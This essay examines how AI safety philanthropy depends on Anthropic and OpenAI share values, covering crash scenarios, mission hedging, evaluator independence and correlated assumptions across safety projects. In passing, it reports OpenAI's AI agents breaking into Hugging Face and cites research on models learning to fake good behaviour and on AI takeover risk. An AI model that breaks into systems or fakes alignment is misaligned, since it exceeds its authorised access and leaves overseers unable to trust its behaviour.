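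The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The same shares were worth about $100 billion at the November low and $166 billion at the December high. That $66 billion rise took less than two weeks and is about 36 times what Manifund expected all funders to give to AI safety in 2026.

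### Pledged, committed and spendable money

Most of the figures in news reports are for pledges, which are promises that donors can still break. Money is legally committed once the donor has transferred it to a charity, and it is spendable once someone can sell the shares and make grants.

The co-founders' pledges are not legally binding. In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated their value at $37.8 billion. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Other observers expect the founders to honor their pledges, partly because they have few other uses for so much money.

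Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of equity with its own shares. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that early employees could have each share they gave matched with three more, and that about half of the staff take part in matching. Charities eventually receive $4 million of Anthropic shares for every $1 million an employee gives at that rate. Many employees give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. The gift is irrevocable, but the donor can wait before recommending where it should go.

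Little of this money can be spent yet. A lock-up prevents many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees from selling or giving away most of their shares until spring 2027. A LessWrong post from early 2026, which relied partly on private information, estimated that employees' donor-advised funds would get $250 million in cash from that year's share sale. That is about 0.2% of the value of the co-founders' pledges at the listing price. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had recorded a non-cash charitable expense. The matching programme therefore already costs shareholders something, but the value of what charities receive still depends on the share price.

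Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Those shares would have been worth $75 billion at the listing price and about $108 billion at $120 a share. Anthropic will wholly own the fund, and has mentioned work on AI's effects on jobs as one possible use for it. It expects its AI safety research to continue inside the company. Outside safety groups therefore have little reason to count on this money.

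Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supply most AI safety funding, were early investors in Anthropic. They moved their stake to an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, claims that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, holds more than $7.7 billion of its shares, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. The claim is unconfirmed, but if it is right, this stake alone could fund more than seven years of Coefficient Giving's AI grants at the 2026 rate. Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also invested early, but there is no reliable public figure for his stake.

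The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI. Olson values this stake at $130 billion, which implies the whole company is worth $500 billion. A 2026 comment on the Effective Altruism Forum used a higher company valuation and put the stake at about $220 billion. Because the foundation already owns the shares, they are legally committed to its charitable purposes, but those include curing diseases as well as AI safety. The foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, which is less than 1% of the stake under either estimate.

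| Source | Approximate value | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share, $162 billion at $120 | Pledged |
| Planned public benefit fund | $75 billion at $83, $108 billion at $120 | Announced, under Anthropic's control |
| Employees' gifts and the company match | No reliable total | Partly committed, mostly locked up until spring |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake | $7.7 billion in September (unconfirmed) | Committed to a non-profit |
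| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130–220 billion | Committed, mostly unsold |

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they spent 10% of it each year, they would give away $37 billion a year. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that she thought annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster. A fall in valuations would shrink the total. It is unknown how much would go to AI safety, since many of these donors also care about global health and animal welfare.

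### A 70% fall in AI shares

A 70% fall would be severe, but Meta's shares lost 64% in 2022. In his 2024 warning about AI shares, Todd estimated from option prices that the chipmaker Nvidia had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value in a year. A commenter using a different measure got about 5%. Under a standard model in which the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve and the expected return is zero, a share with 60% annual volatility has about a 4% chance of being down at least 70% after one year, and a share with 80% volatility has about a 13% chance. Anthropic hasn't been listed long enough to show which volatility fits its shares better.

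Suppose donors have set aside $50 billion for AI safety and give away 10% of whatever they have each year, starting with $5 billion. All AI shares then fall by 70% and stay there. The table shows what happens if the donors hold all, half or none of their money in AI shares. The last two columns show how much more good an extra dollar would do than before the crash, for two values of η, which measures how fast returns diminish.

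| Donors' holdings | Money left | Grants per year | η = 0.375 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI shares | $15.0 billion | $1.5 billion | 1.57 times | 3.33 times |
| Half AI shares, half cash | $32.5 billion | $3.3 billion | 1.18 times | 1.54 times |
| All cash | $50.0 billion | $5.0 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Half AI shares, half other shares that fall 25% | $26.3 billion | $2.6 billion | 1.27 times | 1.90 times |
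| All other shares, which fall 25% | $37.5 billion | $3.8 billion | 1.11 times | 1.33 times |

With full exposure, annual grants would fall below the $1.85 billion that Manifund expected for 2026. Organisations that had hired staff expecting $5 billion a year would have to cut their spending by 70%. If the donors kept paying $5 billion a year instead, they would run out of money in three years. With half their money in cash, they could keep paying that amount for more than six years, which might be long enough for prices to recover.

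The last two rows matter because if AI shares crashed, other shares would probably fall too. AI companies make up a large part of the stock market, and the same recession or rise in interest rates could hurt AI companies and other businesses. A donor who sells her Anthropic shares and buys an index fund is much better protected than one who keeps everything in AI shares, but she would still have less to give after a crash.

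### The case for selling

In a 2026 post on LessWrong, a writer who advises donors argued that the philanthropic portfolio is overexposed to Anthropic and will remain so after the lock-up ends. Under the covariance rule, another dollar in Anthropic is worth less because it pays off when donors who care about the long-term future are already rich. The writer thought that someone free to choose would put only a small fraction of the money in Anthropic.

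The writer gave about five times as much weight to a different reason for selling: other investments could earn more, mostly through borrowing. Some of the writer's collaborators disputed this. The suggested investments were mainly other AI shares, so they would protect donors if Anthropic lost customers to a rival, but not if the whole industry crashed. Borrowing would increase the losses in a crash, and a fund that borrowed a dollar for every dollar of its own would lose everything if AI shares halved.

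Lewars makes a broader case against holding any single share. He cites research by Hendrik Bessembinder on about 26,000 American shares since 1926. Most of them earned less over their lifetimes than one-month government bills, and 4% of the companies produced the entire net gain of the market. These figures probably overstate the risk of holding Anthropic shares, because they include thousands of tiny companies that soon failed. But shares in large companies can also fall quickly. Lewars points out that shares in chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in July 2026.

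Todd explained why AI shares could fall even if AI is useful. By his calculation, spending on AI chips made sense only if AI software earned hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years and close to a trillion by 2030. Investors might sell if revenue merely failed to double in one year. He also expected a crash to hurt AI safety in other ways. People who had warned about powerful AI might look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and new laws would be harder to pass.

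Donors can protect the field without selling everything. Lewars advises them to work out how much they can securely commit over the next two years. For a donor who gives 10% of her wealth annually, selling a fifth of her shares when the lock-up ends would cover two years of grants at the original rate. Charities could then plan for those years whatever happened to the share price.

Employees can't do much before spring. According to the LessWrong post about staff donations, their contracts forbid even loans secured on their shares. In the meantime, donors outside the company could leave AI shares out of their portfolios, though they have much less money than Anthropic's shareholders.

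### The case for holding

The main reason to keep the shares is that they might rise. Todd, who held AI shares himself when he issued his warning, imagined in a reply to a critic that AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to more than 50%. Their shares would do about ten times as well as the market, so a donor who held an index fund would give up 90% of the possible return in the scenarios where AI mattered most. The argument is weaker for a donor deciding now, because AI companies have already grown. If they made up 25% of the market and rose to 50%, their shares would do only twice as well.

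How much to hold depends on both the expected return and η. Suppose that over the next few years AI shares have a 30% chance of falling by 70% and a 70% chance of rising by a fixed amount, while cash keeps its value. The table shows the best fraction of the community's money to keep in AI shares if the community doesn't borrow.

| Rise if there is no crash | Average return | η = 0.375 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
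|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 60% | 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 14% | 90% | 40% | 21% |
| 60% | 21% | 100% | 50% | 26% |

A donor who accepts η = 0.375 and expects high returns can therefore defend a portfolio that is almost entirely AI shares. With logarithmic utility, even a tripling of the share price in the good case would justify putting only 85% of the portfolio in AI shares. These odds are invented, but they show that to defend a nearly all-AI portfolio, a donor who is optimistic about AI shares also needs reasons to think that returns to AI safety funding diminish slowly, or that a crash is unlikely.

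An American employee who sells shares that have gained value usually owes tax on the gain. She can avoid this by giving the shares to a donor-advised fund, which can sell them tax-free. This is a reason to give shares instead of cash, but not a reason for the fund to keep them. Limits on how much she can deduct in one year may lead her to spread her gifts over several years, in which case the value of the later gifts depends on the share price.

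If the co-founders sold most of their shares, they might lose influence over how Anthropic handles safety. That influence could matter more than the money if they would use their votes well. A company can solve this problem by giving founders shares with extra votes, so that they can sell most of their holdings and stay in control. The LessWrong writer hoped for this arrangement.

Investors may take heavy selling by founders as a sign that something is wrong. The pledged shares are about 7.5% of the company, more than the roughly 6% that Anthropic sold at its listing, so the founders could not sell them all in a few days without depressing the price. The LessWrong writer used an AI model to estimate that selling 10% of the company steadily over six months would lower the price by 8%, but called the figure unstable. Some of this loss would come whenever the founders sold, even if they waited.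 They could announce a fixed schedule in advance to give investors less reason to read each sale as bad news.

The arguments for holding shares to keep votes or to avoid sending a signal by selling apply to founders. An ordinary employee with a few million dollars of shares has no real influence over the company, and nobody will notice when she sells. Her best reason to hold is that she expects the shares to beat other investments by enough to compensate for the added risk, and many people who work at a successful company are too confident of this.

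### Mission hedging

Some donors hold shares in AI companies because they think the shares will be worth most when AI advances quickly and safety work is most urgent. This is called mission hedging. If AI progress stalls, the donors will have less money but also less need for it.

In 2022 Michael Dickens modelled whether donors who fund AI safety should invest in AI companies. In his model, a donor sells a little of her existing portfolio and buys either a basket of AI shares or a diversified portfolio that earns the best return for its risk. She borrows to bring either option up to the same volatility, 30% a year. His main model assumes that the good money does is proportional to AI progress. Which option is better depends mostly on how unpredictable that progress is and how closely AI shares follow it.

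Dickens had no direct measure of either, so he used substitutes:

| Quantity | Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of AI progress | Revenue of whole industries, 1973–2013 | 17.6–19.9% |
| | Scores on AI benchmarks, 1985–2019 | 15.4% |
| | Forecasts of when general AI will arrive | 4.3–8.9% |
| Correlation between shares and progress | Industries' share returns and their revenue | 0.21 |
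| | Chip companies' shares and AI benchmark scores | 0.17 |
| | The S&P 500 and AI benchmark scores | 0.15 |

He took 0.5 as the highest plausible correlation. Chip shares tracked AI benchmarks barely better than the American market as a whole, so they were a poor hedge. Mission hedging usually did worse than the diversified portfolio. It did worse than a portfolio chosen to beat the market even under optimistic assumptions, but it could do better than an ordinary global portfolio if AI progress was volatile and the correlation was high. Hedging also looked better if AI shares were likely to beat the market. In a version of the model where safety research accumulates until powerful AI arrives, he found no reasonable inputs that favoured hedging.

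Harris's formula for the mission-correlated return shows why the benefit is small. Suppose impact per dollar moves in proportion to AI progress. With a correlation of 0.2, share volatility of 60% and Dickens's average of 13.7% for progress, the hedge is worth 1.6 percentage points of return a year. With his highest figures, a correlation of 0.5 and 19.9% for progress, it is worth 6 points.

However, AI shares are less attractive if other donors already hold them. If half of the community's money is already in AI shares with a volatility of 60%, and the other half is uncorrelated with them, a further investment in AI shares needs an extra return of 0.5 × 0.6² = 18 percentage points a year when η is 1, or about 7 when η is 0.375. The benefit from mission hedging might make up most of this extra return if returns to spending diminish slowly and AI shares are an excellent hedge, but otherwise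 it falls far short.

Dickens called his utility functions a weak point and admitted that he had more or less made them up. His data end before AI companies earned large revenues, and Anthropic's income probably depends more directly on AI progress than chip makers' income did in 2010. But progress at Anthropic is different from AI progress in general. The LessWrong writer thought Anthropic's success could make safety money either more or less valuable. Donors might get better access to its models, but the company would also do some of the most useful safety work itself, leaving less for charities.

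A crash can also come when safety money is badly needed. AI could keep improving while competition drives down prices, so the technology spreads but its makers earn little. An AI accident could both frighten investors and make safety research more urgent. Todd thought shares could fall while capabilities kept advancing, for example because businesses were slow to adopt AI.

Suppose that a community holds only AI shares, which either double or fall by 70%, and that fast AI progress doubles the good that a given amount of funding does. With logarithmic utility, a further dollar would be worth the following amounts, compared with a dollar today when progress is slow:

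| | Shares double | Shares fall 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast AI progress | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Slow AI progress | 0.5 | 3.3 |

A dollar for safety work is worth most when progress is fast and AI shares have crashed, which is when those shares pay little. It is also worth more in a crash with slow progress than in a boom with fast progress. This would reverse only if fast progress multiplied the value of safety work by more than 6.7. A community with few AI shares might still want some as a hedge, but one that already holds many has hedged too much.

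One commenter on Todd's warning suggested the opposite strategy, holding investments that rise when AI shares fall. If safety research is likely to succeed only when there is plenty of time, money may do the most good in worlds where AI slows down. Mission hedging therefore depends on the unsettled question of whether a dollar spent on safety research does more good when time is short or when there is enough time to use the results.

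### Evaluators and critics who depend on the same shares

Wealth from AI shares could also affect how people judge AI companies. A commenter on the LessWrong argument for selling observed that an investor in AI has a reason to hope for a boom and play down the risks. The organisations she funds may come to share this motive. *ea as a moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a company's employees could become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee it.

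Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026 recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, led the revision. He has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for possible reviewers. A reviewer that owns no shares in the company can therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

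Safety organisations differ in whose money they accept. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It has also turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so its reporting on this subject is also connected to the money.

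The Next Web described independent scrutiny of AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Its example was Redwood Research, which received about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and was one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The Next Web argued that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI companies just as the case for checking them grew stronger. The budget would probably shrink, but the case would grow stronger only if something like an accident caused the crash. If shares fell because AI had stopped improving, the case might weaken. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* similarly traces much of the money for AI watchdogs to a single pipeline through Coefficient Giving.

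Bass goes further and accuses METR of being on Anthropic's payroll. Bass argues that Good Ventures' Anthropic shares pay for the groups that fund METR, so METR would threaten its own funding if it harmed the company. The same money supports journalism about the dangers of AI, which Bass thinks helps Anthropic by creating demand for regulation. On the opposite side of the debate, Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

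Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, answered the general suspicion in his interview with Smith by saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said his organisation lacked the personal stakes others had in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. The transfer of Moskovitz and Tuna's shares to a non-profit partly supports him, because the couple will not get richer if Anthropic does well. But the non-profit will still have more to give away, and a grantmaker may care about that as much as about personal wealth.

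The accusations combine two incentives, and fear of offending donors is a bigger danger to an evaluator's judgement than concern about the share price. Suppose that donors hold $50 billion of AI shares and that an evaluator's critical report lowers the price by 5%. The donors lose $2.5 billion, but if they cut all their grants in proportion, the evaluator loses only 5% of its income from them. If the report offends its main donor, the evaluator could lose that donor's whole contribution. METR's policy deals with the fear of offending donors who are company executives, but a rule about who may donate can't remove the effect of the share price on other donors' wealth.

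A public test of critics' independence came just before the listing, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), calls the signatories a rare coalition. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants faster AI development. In *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), the journalist Ana Maria Constantin reported the Center's further charges that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

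Safety groups that hope for donations from Anthropic's staff might be afraid to sign such a statement. The published list includes the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ControlAI and several PauseAI groups, but nobody from METR, Redwood Research or FAR.AI. Fear of losing funding could explain this pattern, but so could the groups' existing views. The groups that signed have long opposed the race to build more powerful AI, while those that are missing work with AI companies and may disagree with the statement. An evaluator might also refuse to sign any statement about a company it assesses, to look impartial.

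Geoffrey Irving's signature counts against the simplest version of the charge. He is the chief scientist of Resolution, the research organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026. If grantees expected Coefficient Giving to punish criticism of Anthropic, he had more to lose than almost anyone. But Resolution already had its grant, and a small group still waiting for its first donation from Anthropic's employees may be more cautious.

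Better evidence would come from the reasons people give privately for not signing, or from what happens to the signatories' funding after the lock-up ends. Evaluators could also publish how much of their income comes from people and foundations with large holdings in the companies they assess. Those figures would not rule out the possibility that evaluators agree with Anthropic because many of them shared its staff's view of AI before anyone had shares to give away.

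## Shared beliefs as a source of correlated bets on AI

Safety organisations can have different donors, staff and offices and still fail together because they planned their work around the same belief about AI. A charity that trains doctoral students and a campaign for an international treaty have little in common, but both need years to have an effect. If transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives in 2029, both will be too late.

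Other beliefs link projects in the same way. Many research teams assume that better training methods can make today's kind of AI safe. Many people have chosen jobs on the assumption that safety-minded people should help build the most advanced models. Someone who takes such a job stakes years of her career on that assumption, and she can't diversify by holding several jobs at once. Under the portfolio argument, other people's careers provide that diversification, but only if they don't depend on the same assumption.

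### Twenty projects and one assumption

Suppose a field has twenty projects, each with a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all fail is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%.

Now suppose that all twenty depend on an assumption that is 50% likely to be true. If it is true, each project succeeds 20% of the time, and if it is false, they all fail. Each project still has a 10% chance, and the field can still expect two successes. But the chance of at least one success is now

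0.5 × (1 − 0.8²⁰) = 49%.

Adding more projects can't raise the chance that at least one succeeds above 50%. The link between projects would also be hard to detect from their results, because the correlation between any two is only 0.11. Both would succeed 2% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent.

The field would do better if some people worked on the opposite assumption. Suppose that projects designed for the opposite case also succeed 20% of the time when it holds. If one of the twenty projects switches, the chance of at least one success rises from 49% to 59%, although that project is no more likely to succeed than before. If ten switch, the chance rises to 89%. Some projects should switch even when the opposite assumption is unlikely:

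| Chance that the main assumption is true | At least one success if all 20 rely on it | Best split | At least one success with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49% | 10 and 10 | 89% |
| 80% | 79% | 13 and 7 | 91% |
| 95% | 94% | 17 and 3 | 95% |

In the second row, a project that relies on the less likely assumption has a 4% chance of success, compared with 16% for the others. Seven of the twenty teams should still choose such projects if the field needs only one success. But if every success does the same amount of good, all twenty should rely on the more likely assumption, because they can then expect 3.2 successes instead of 2.4. The value of variety depends on how much a second success adds. One reliable way to make AI safe might be enough, but persuading a second government may do nearly as much good as persuading the first.

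Research is often closer to the case where one success is enough. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) modelled two rival teams and assumed that society benefits only from the better result. If one team moves to a less similar project, the other becomes more likely to succeed when the first fails. This helps society but not the team that moved, so each team has too little incentive to move. Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". Altruists who care only about solving the problem would have that incentive, but many altruists also compete for grants, jobs and credit.

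Mandler (2011) described a related problem that can arise even without rivalry. Scientists who each pick the project with the highest expected value may favour slight variations on existing work and neglect new lines of research that can lead to valuable later projects. Altruists who follow the portfolio argument could make the same mistake if they count only what their own project might achieve.

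Safety techniques can share assumptions too. AI companies hope to combine several imperfect techniques so that one works when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if their failures always coincide.

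Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques with seven conditions under which they might fail. Learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model are all cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including models learning early to fake good behaviour and answers being no easier to judge than to produce. Only a proposed "Scientist AI", which answers questions without pursuing goals, avoids the danger that a model generalises wrongly from its safety training.

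These ratings are Dung and Mai's own judgements, not test results, and their table and text disagree about two of the techniques. But the arithmetic justifies their advice that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions from the others.

### The bet on safety-minded companies

The belief that safety-minded people should help build advanced AI has affected the whole movement. Open Philanthropy (March 2017) explained why it was giving $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership rather than from the money. Karnofsky, its executive director at the time, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups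 that worked only on reducing risk.

When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising it and shared a house with Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Hoffman (2017), an early critic, wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman thought OpenAI mainly gained approval from the grant, because a prominent safety funder had publicly taken its side.

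In late 2020 and early 2021, the Amodeis left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic. Dario Amodei argued that researchers need models close to the state of the art to study their dangers, but said in 2022 that Anthropic should not race ahead of other companies. People who favour working at AI companies also expect safety-minded staff to influence their colleagues, do well-funded research and warn governments if something goes wrong.

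Critics say that these companies have sped up a race they hoped to make safer. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they mainly produce research that hastens superhuman AI, and that people who join to work only on safety misunderstand the companies' incentives. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that every leading company underinvests in safety because falling behind would do it too much harm. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused both companies of "playing with our lives".

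The 2017 grant probably changed the pace of AI very little, because OpenAI already existed and had other sources of money. It is also hard to establish what Karnofsky achieved on the board, since nobody knows what the other directors would have done without him. Anthropic's founding is a better test of the strategy because it added another leading developer, although its founders might otherwise have built advanced models somewhere else.

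People who never made this bet also live with the result. Suppose that the twenty projects are independent again, and that a new safety-minded company is equally likely to slow the race down or speed it up. Each project's chance of success rises from 10% to 15% if the race slows, because there is more time, and falls to 5% if it speeds up. The average chance for each project is still 10%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 88% to 80%. Someone who has spent her career campaigning for a pause in AI development, and owns no shares in the company, is as exposed to this risk as an early Anthropic employee.

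### How far people in the field agree

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that around 2019 Open Philanthropy's researchers were investigating hypotheses summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." A movement that accepted all four without question would have few projects ready for a world in which any of them was false. Surveys suggest that people in AI safety mostly agree that the danger is serious but disagree about its size and what to do.

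In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in the field surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
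| Year by which AGI is 50% likely | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

The dates are close enough together to affect many plans at once. A student who started a six-year doctorate in autumn 2026 would finish in 2032, just before the median date. By contrast, in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of answers about when machines could do all human work ranged from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the 2023 question used a more demanding threshold and AI has advanced a great deal since.

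The leaders disagreed more about priorities. Almost three quarters wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on the danger that AI itself will take over, while the others leaned towards less. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three areas that most needed additional resources.

One commenter objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their outlook, given them memos by influential figures to read, and presented the guests' agreement as agreement across the field. The organisers replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos. The objection matters because people who learn from the same sources tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of every pair of guests had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 59 opinions would be only about as reliable as the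 average of two independent ones.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average for each group.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
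| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The safety researchers' answers stand out, but their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. Most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. A more useful finding is that beliefs were correlated across the whole sample. Experts who expected AI to remain a tool without goals also tended to think that its risks were overstated and that people could always switch it off. A team that is wrong about one of these questions is therefore likely to be wrong about the others.

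Effective altruists as a whole have more varied priorities. In the movement's 2024 survey, 35% of the roughly 1,850 people who rated causes called AI risk a top priority, compared with 30% for global health. Those most involved in the movement rated AI higher. The survey also asked whether respondents endorsed being roughly risk-neutral even if this made them more likely to have no impact. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed, so many members evidently don't accept the portfolio argument's conclusion, or at least don't want to act on it.

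Members may also overestimate how much they agree. In 2024 surveys reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, effective altruists expected others in the movement to rate AI and other existential risks as the most promising causes, but respondents actually rated global health and animal welfare higher. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, reports more opposition to the field's standard views than its author expected.

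People disagree most clearly about strategy. In a small online poll of effective altruists, 13% of 39 voters wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some form of pause now, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event happened or a threshold was reached. Another 31% preferred other regulation, and the rest were neutral or wanted a safety-minded American company to go faster. Of the 27 who answered a second question, about 70% thought it acceptable to work at an AI company. They split roughly evenly over whether this included work to make models more capable. Even this small group held nearly incompatible views, but the voters chose to take part, so the percentages may not represent the movement.

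People who take the same danger seriously have also made opposite career choices. Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model. In October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped to make modern AI possible, urged employees who prioritise safety to leave the leading companies. Others have stayed and asked for change, including more than 1,300 employees who signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if its main rivals verifiably did the same, so part of the dispute is about whether one company should act alone.

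### When variety is worth its cost

People who share an outlook can divide up the work and build on one another's results. If they are right, effort spent on the alternatives is largely wasted. Variety is useful only when the alternatives have a reasonable chance of being right. In the example of the twenty projects, if the main assumption were 99% likely, no project should switch to the opposite assumption.

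Carlsmith considers the early focus on "AI soon" prescient, and AI's rapid progress since then supports this view. A movement with more varied beliefs in 2019 would have put more effort into preparing for slow progress. The actual movement made a correlated bet that appears to have been right, at least on timing.

Strategies can also work against each other, which shares in different companies usually don't. A campaigner who wants to stop AI development and an engineer who wants the safest company to lead it make each other's jobs harder. If half the movement pursued each strategy, their efforts might partly cancel out. Research teams that test different techniques rarely have this problem.

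In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky proposed that Open Philanthropy put substantial resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible. He used "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as proven help for the global poor, better treatment of farm animals or protection against global catastrophes. His main reason was diminishing returns. He guessed that in a cause such as AI risk, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. His argument didn't rest on caution, since he was willing to risk achieving nothing if the expected good was high enough.

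Suppose a funder has enough money for ten grants and is choosing between ten worldviews. One grant does five units of good under the best worldview and one unit under each of the other nine. If all ten grants go to the best worldview, they do only twice as much good as one grant there, or 2 × 5 = 10 units. If each worldview gets one grant, the total is 5 + 9 = 14 units. With these returns, an equal split does more good than giving everything to the best worldview as long as a grant there does less than nine times as much good as a grant elsewhere.

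Karnofsky's guess corresponds to an η of about 0.7. If returns diminish at that rate at every scale, the funder can do still more good, about 15.7 units, by giving the best worldview slightly more than half the money and dividing the rest equally among the others. A funder with a favourite worldview should therefore give it extra money, but not all of it.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the calculation fails when one worldview looks thousands of times better than the others. For such cases he suggested a fairness argument. If people with different values didn't yet know which of them would be rich, they might agree that whoever got the money would support some of everyone's causes. He also wanted to keep experienced staff in several areas in case Open Philanthropy changed its mind. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018), he later proposed dividing capital into "buckets"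 for different worldviews. The size of each bucket would depend on how plausible the worldview was, how much was at stake if it was correct, and what such fairness agreements required.

Karnofsky recommended this approach only to large funders, not to someone who gives $100,000 a year. But if small donors all choose the same cause for the same reasons, any variety in the causes funded has to come from someone else.

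Dividing money between causes does little to diversify the assumptions within each one. A funder could support global health, animal welfare and AI safety and still have all its AI grants rely on the same view of when AGI will arrive. Karnofsky admitted that Open Philanthropy was making relatively few bets and that its reasoning about them had common elements.

A funder could apply his idea within AI safety by listing what each project assumes about AI, then adding up how much of its budget would be wasted if each assumption were false. Suppose 90% of its grants would be useless if AGI arrived after 2040, which it thinks is 20% likely. It probably hasn't yet funded the best projects for that case, so its next grant might do more good there than on another project that needs AGI to arrive by 2040.

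## How one member's failed bet harms the reputation and legal position of others

A project based on a wrong assumption wastes the money and years people put into it, and some failures also hurt people who had no part in the bet. After FTX collapsed, its grantees received demands for money they had already spent, and charities that had never dealt with the company had to defend their membership in the same movement. Premise 4 of the portfolio argument, that a failed bet loses no more than its stake, does not account for these losses.

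### A bet that is good for its maker and bad for the group

Suppose a member stakes S on a venture that returns R with probability p. If it fails, there is a chance s that the failure becomes a scandal, which costs each of the n other members an amount c. The bet's expected value to the community is then

pR − S − (1 − p) · s · n · c.

Someone who considers only the venture's own returns leaves out the last term. With a stake of $1 million and a 10% chance of getting back $20 million, the first two terms add up to an expected gain of $1 million. The table shows how much damage a scandal must do to cancel this gain.

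| Share of failures that become scandals | Total damage that cancels the gain | Damage to each of 200 other members |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.1 million | $5,600 |
| 20% | $5.6 million | $28,000 |
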